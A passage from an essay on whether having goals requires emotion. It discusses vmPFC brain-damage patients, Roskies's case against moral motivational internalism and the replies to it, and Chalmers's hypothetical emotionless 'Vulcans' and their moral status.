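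This explanation fits vmPFC patients' weaker effort for strangers and weaker commitment in the fishing game, but not their normal effort for their own rewards or EVR's keen interest in restaurants. Hacker offers the idea as something to investigate. To test it, researchers would need to measure caring separately from emotion and effort, and it isn't obvious how they could.

### Moral judgement without motivation

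If believing that something matters could motivate people by itself, they might not need emotion to have goals. Philosophers have mostly debated this question for moral beliefs. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation*, strong motivational internalists think that anyone who judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation to avoid it, even if self-interest outweighs that motivation.

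Adina Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, argues that internalists must either weaken their claim or give it up. They can weaken it, for instance by applying it only to fully rational people, but then it has little bearing on real people. She thinks evidence from brain damage refutes the stronger claim. People with vmPFC damage often answer moral questions much as other people do, as EVR did when Damasio's colleague asked about stealing a drug. Roskies concludes that such patients know what is right but that this knowledge does not motivate them. Part of her evidence is that they lack the normal sweat response to emotionally charged pictures.

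Kennett and Fine, in *Could there be an empirical test for internalism?*, deny that Roskies's evidence from patients with brain damage undermines internalism. In a reply to another critic, Roskies (2006) lists Kennett and Fine among the philosophers who use two standard defences. One is that the patients lack moral concepts. The other is that they make moral judgements only in an "inverted commas" sense, reporting what other people call wrong without judging it wrong themselves.

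Someone who had moral concepts for 35 years seems unlikely to lose them and still reason well about whether a psychiatrist should treat an unpopular patient. The inverted-commas defence, that EVR knew the expected answers without accepting them, is harder to dismiss because the tests were about fictional people. But if the only evidence that a patient does not accept an answer is that it does not motivate them, the defence is circular.

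The evidence that the patients have no motivation is also weak. Sweating is a poor measure of motivation, since people with auto-activation deficit sweated at the prospect of money without working harder for more of it. When Lockwood's vmPFC patients agreed to work for a stranger, they usually squeezed hard enough, so they had some motivation to help, although the times they fell short looked like judgements with too little motivation behind them. They may have wanted to please the experimenter, but the experiment does not show that a moral judgement left them completely unmoved.

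If Roskies is right, a moral belief is not enough to give someone a goal, but it would not follow that emotion is what else is needed. The professor with damage to his caudate nucleus is a possible counterexample to Roskies, because he said he did things only because he ought to, though he was talking about eating and getting out of bed more than about morality.

### Vulcans

No known patient has lost all feeling and kept the ability to act, so Chalmers imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who perceive, think and act consciously but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They are more extreme than the Vulcans of *Star Trek*, who have emotions and control them. The nearest real case he mentions is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who can't feel physical pain and has little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but has plenty of positive feelings.

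Chalmers thinks that Vulcans could still have goals. A Vulcan might try to advance science because it judged science to be important, though it would not eat good food for enjoyment. Its aim would lead it to choose suitable projects and work on them, as desires normally do. He adds that ordinary people do many things that bring them no pleasure. But they often do these things to avoid something worse, such as an argument or a fine, which would not bother a Vulcan.

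He also relies on Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, and says neuroscientists think each can occur without the other. But Vulcans need wanting without liking, which the animal experiments did not clearly show, and Berridge's wanting is more like craving a snack than deciding, after reflection, to advance science. The neuroscience makes motivated Vulcans somewhat more plausible, but it is far from showing that a human brain could work like theirs.

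Another philosopher, Luke Roelofs, is undecided about whether Vulcans are possible. Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, reports that some theories of how consciousness relates to motivation would rule them out, and that Roelofs finds these theories "neither obviously correct nor obviously false". Shepherd points out that even abstract human thinking involves feelings such as curiosity and mental effort, so a Vulcan scientist would have to do research without finding anything interesting. But he doubts that thinking must involve such feelings in every possible being, since people readily talk about unconscious desires.

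The same disagreement extends to whether Vulcans would matter morally. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. Smithies replies that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for convenience, although a rainforest has no welfare of its own. Chalmers answers that killing a Vulcan would be about as bad as killing a human, even if it affected nobody else. Roelofs takes a position between them, arguing that a being matters morally if it has conscious states that motivate it by giving it reasons to act, even if those states are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Vulcans would then matter if they could be motivated in this way.

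Smithies thinks Vulcans could not have reasons to act, because only a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure can ultimately give anyone such a reason. A Vulcan might believe that science is important, but Smithies argues that an unjustified belief can't justify acting on it, and that a justified one only passes on whatever reasons support it. Chalmers replies that the same argument would threaten beliefs about mathematics, which people seem able to justify without appealing to pleasure. This reply is partly persuasive, but Smithies could still say that mathematical beliefs don't have to move anyone to act, so the comparison leaves out the disputed connection between the Vulcan's belief and action.

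If Vulcans are possible, they are a counterexample to the claim that goals need feeling, but not to pjeby's broader claim, because a being that judges science more important than stamp collecting still ranks outcomes as better or worse.
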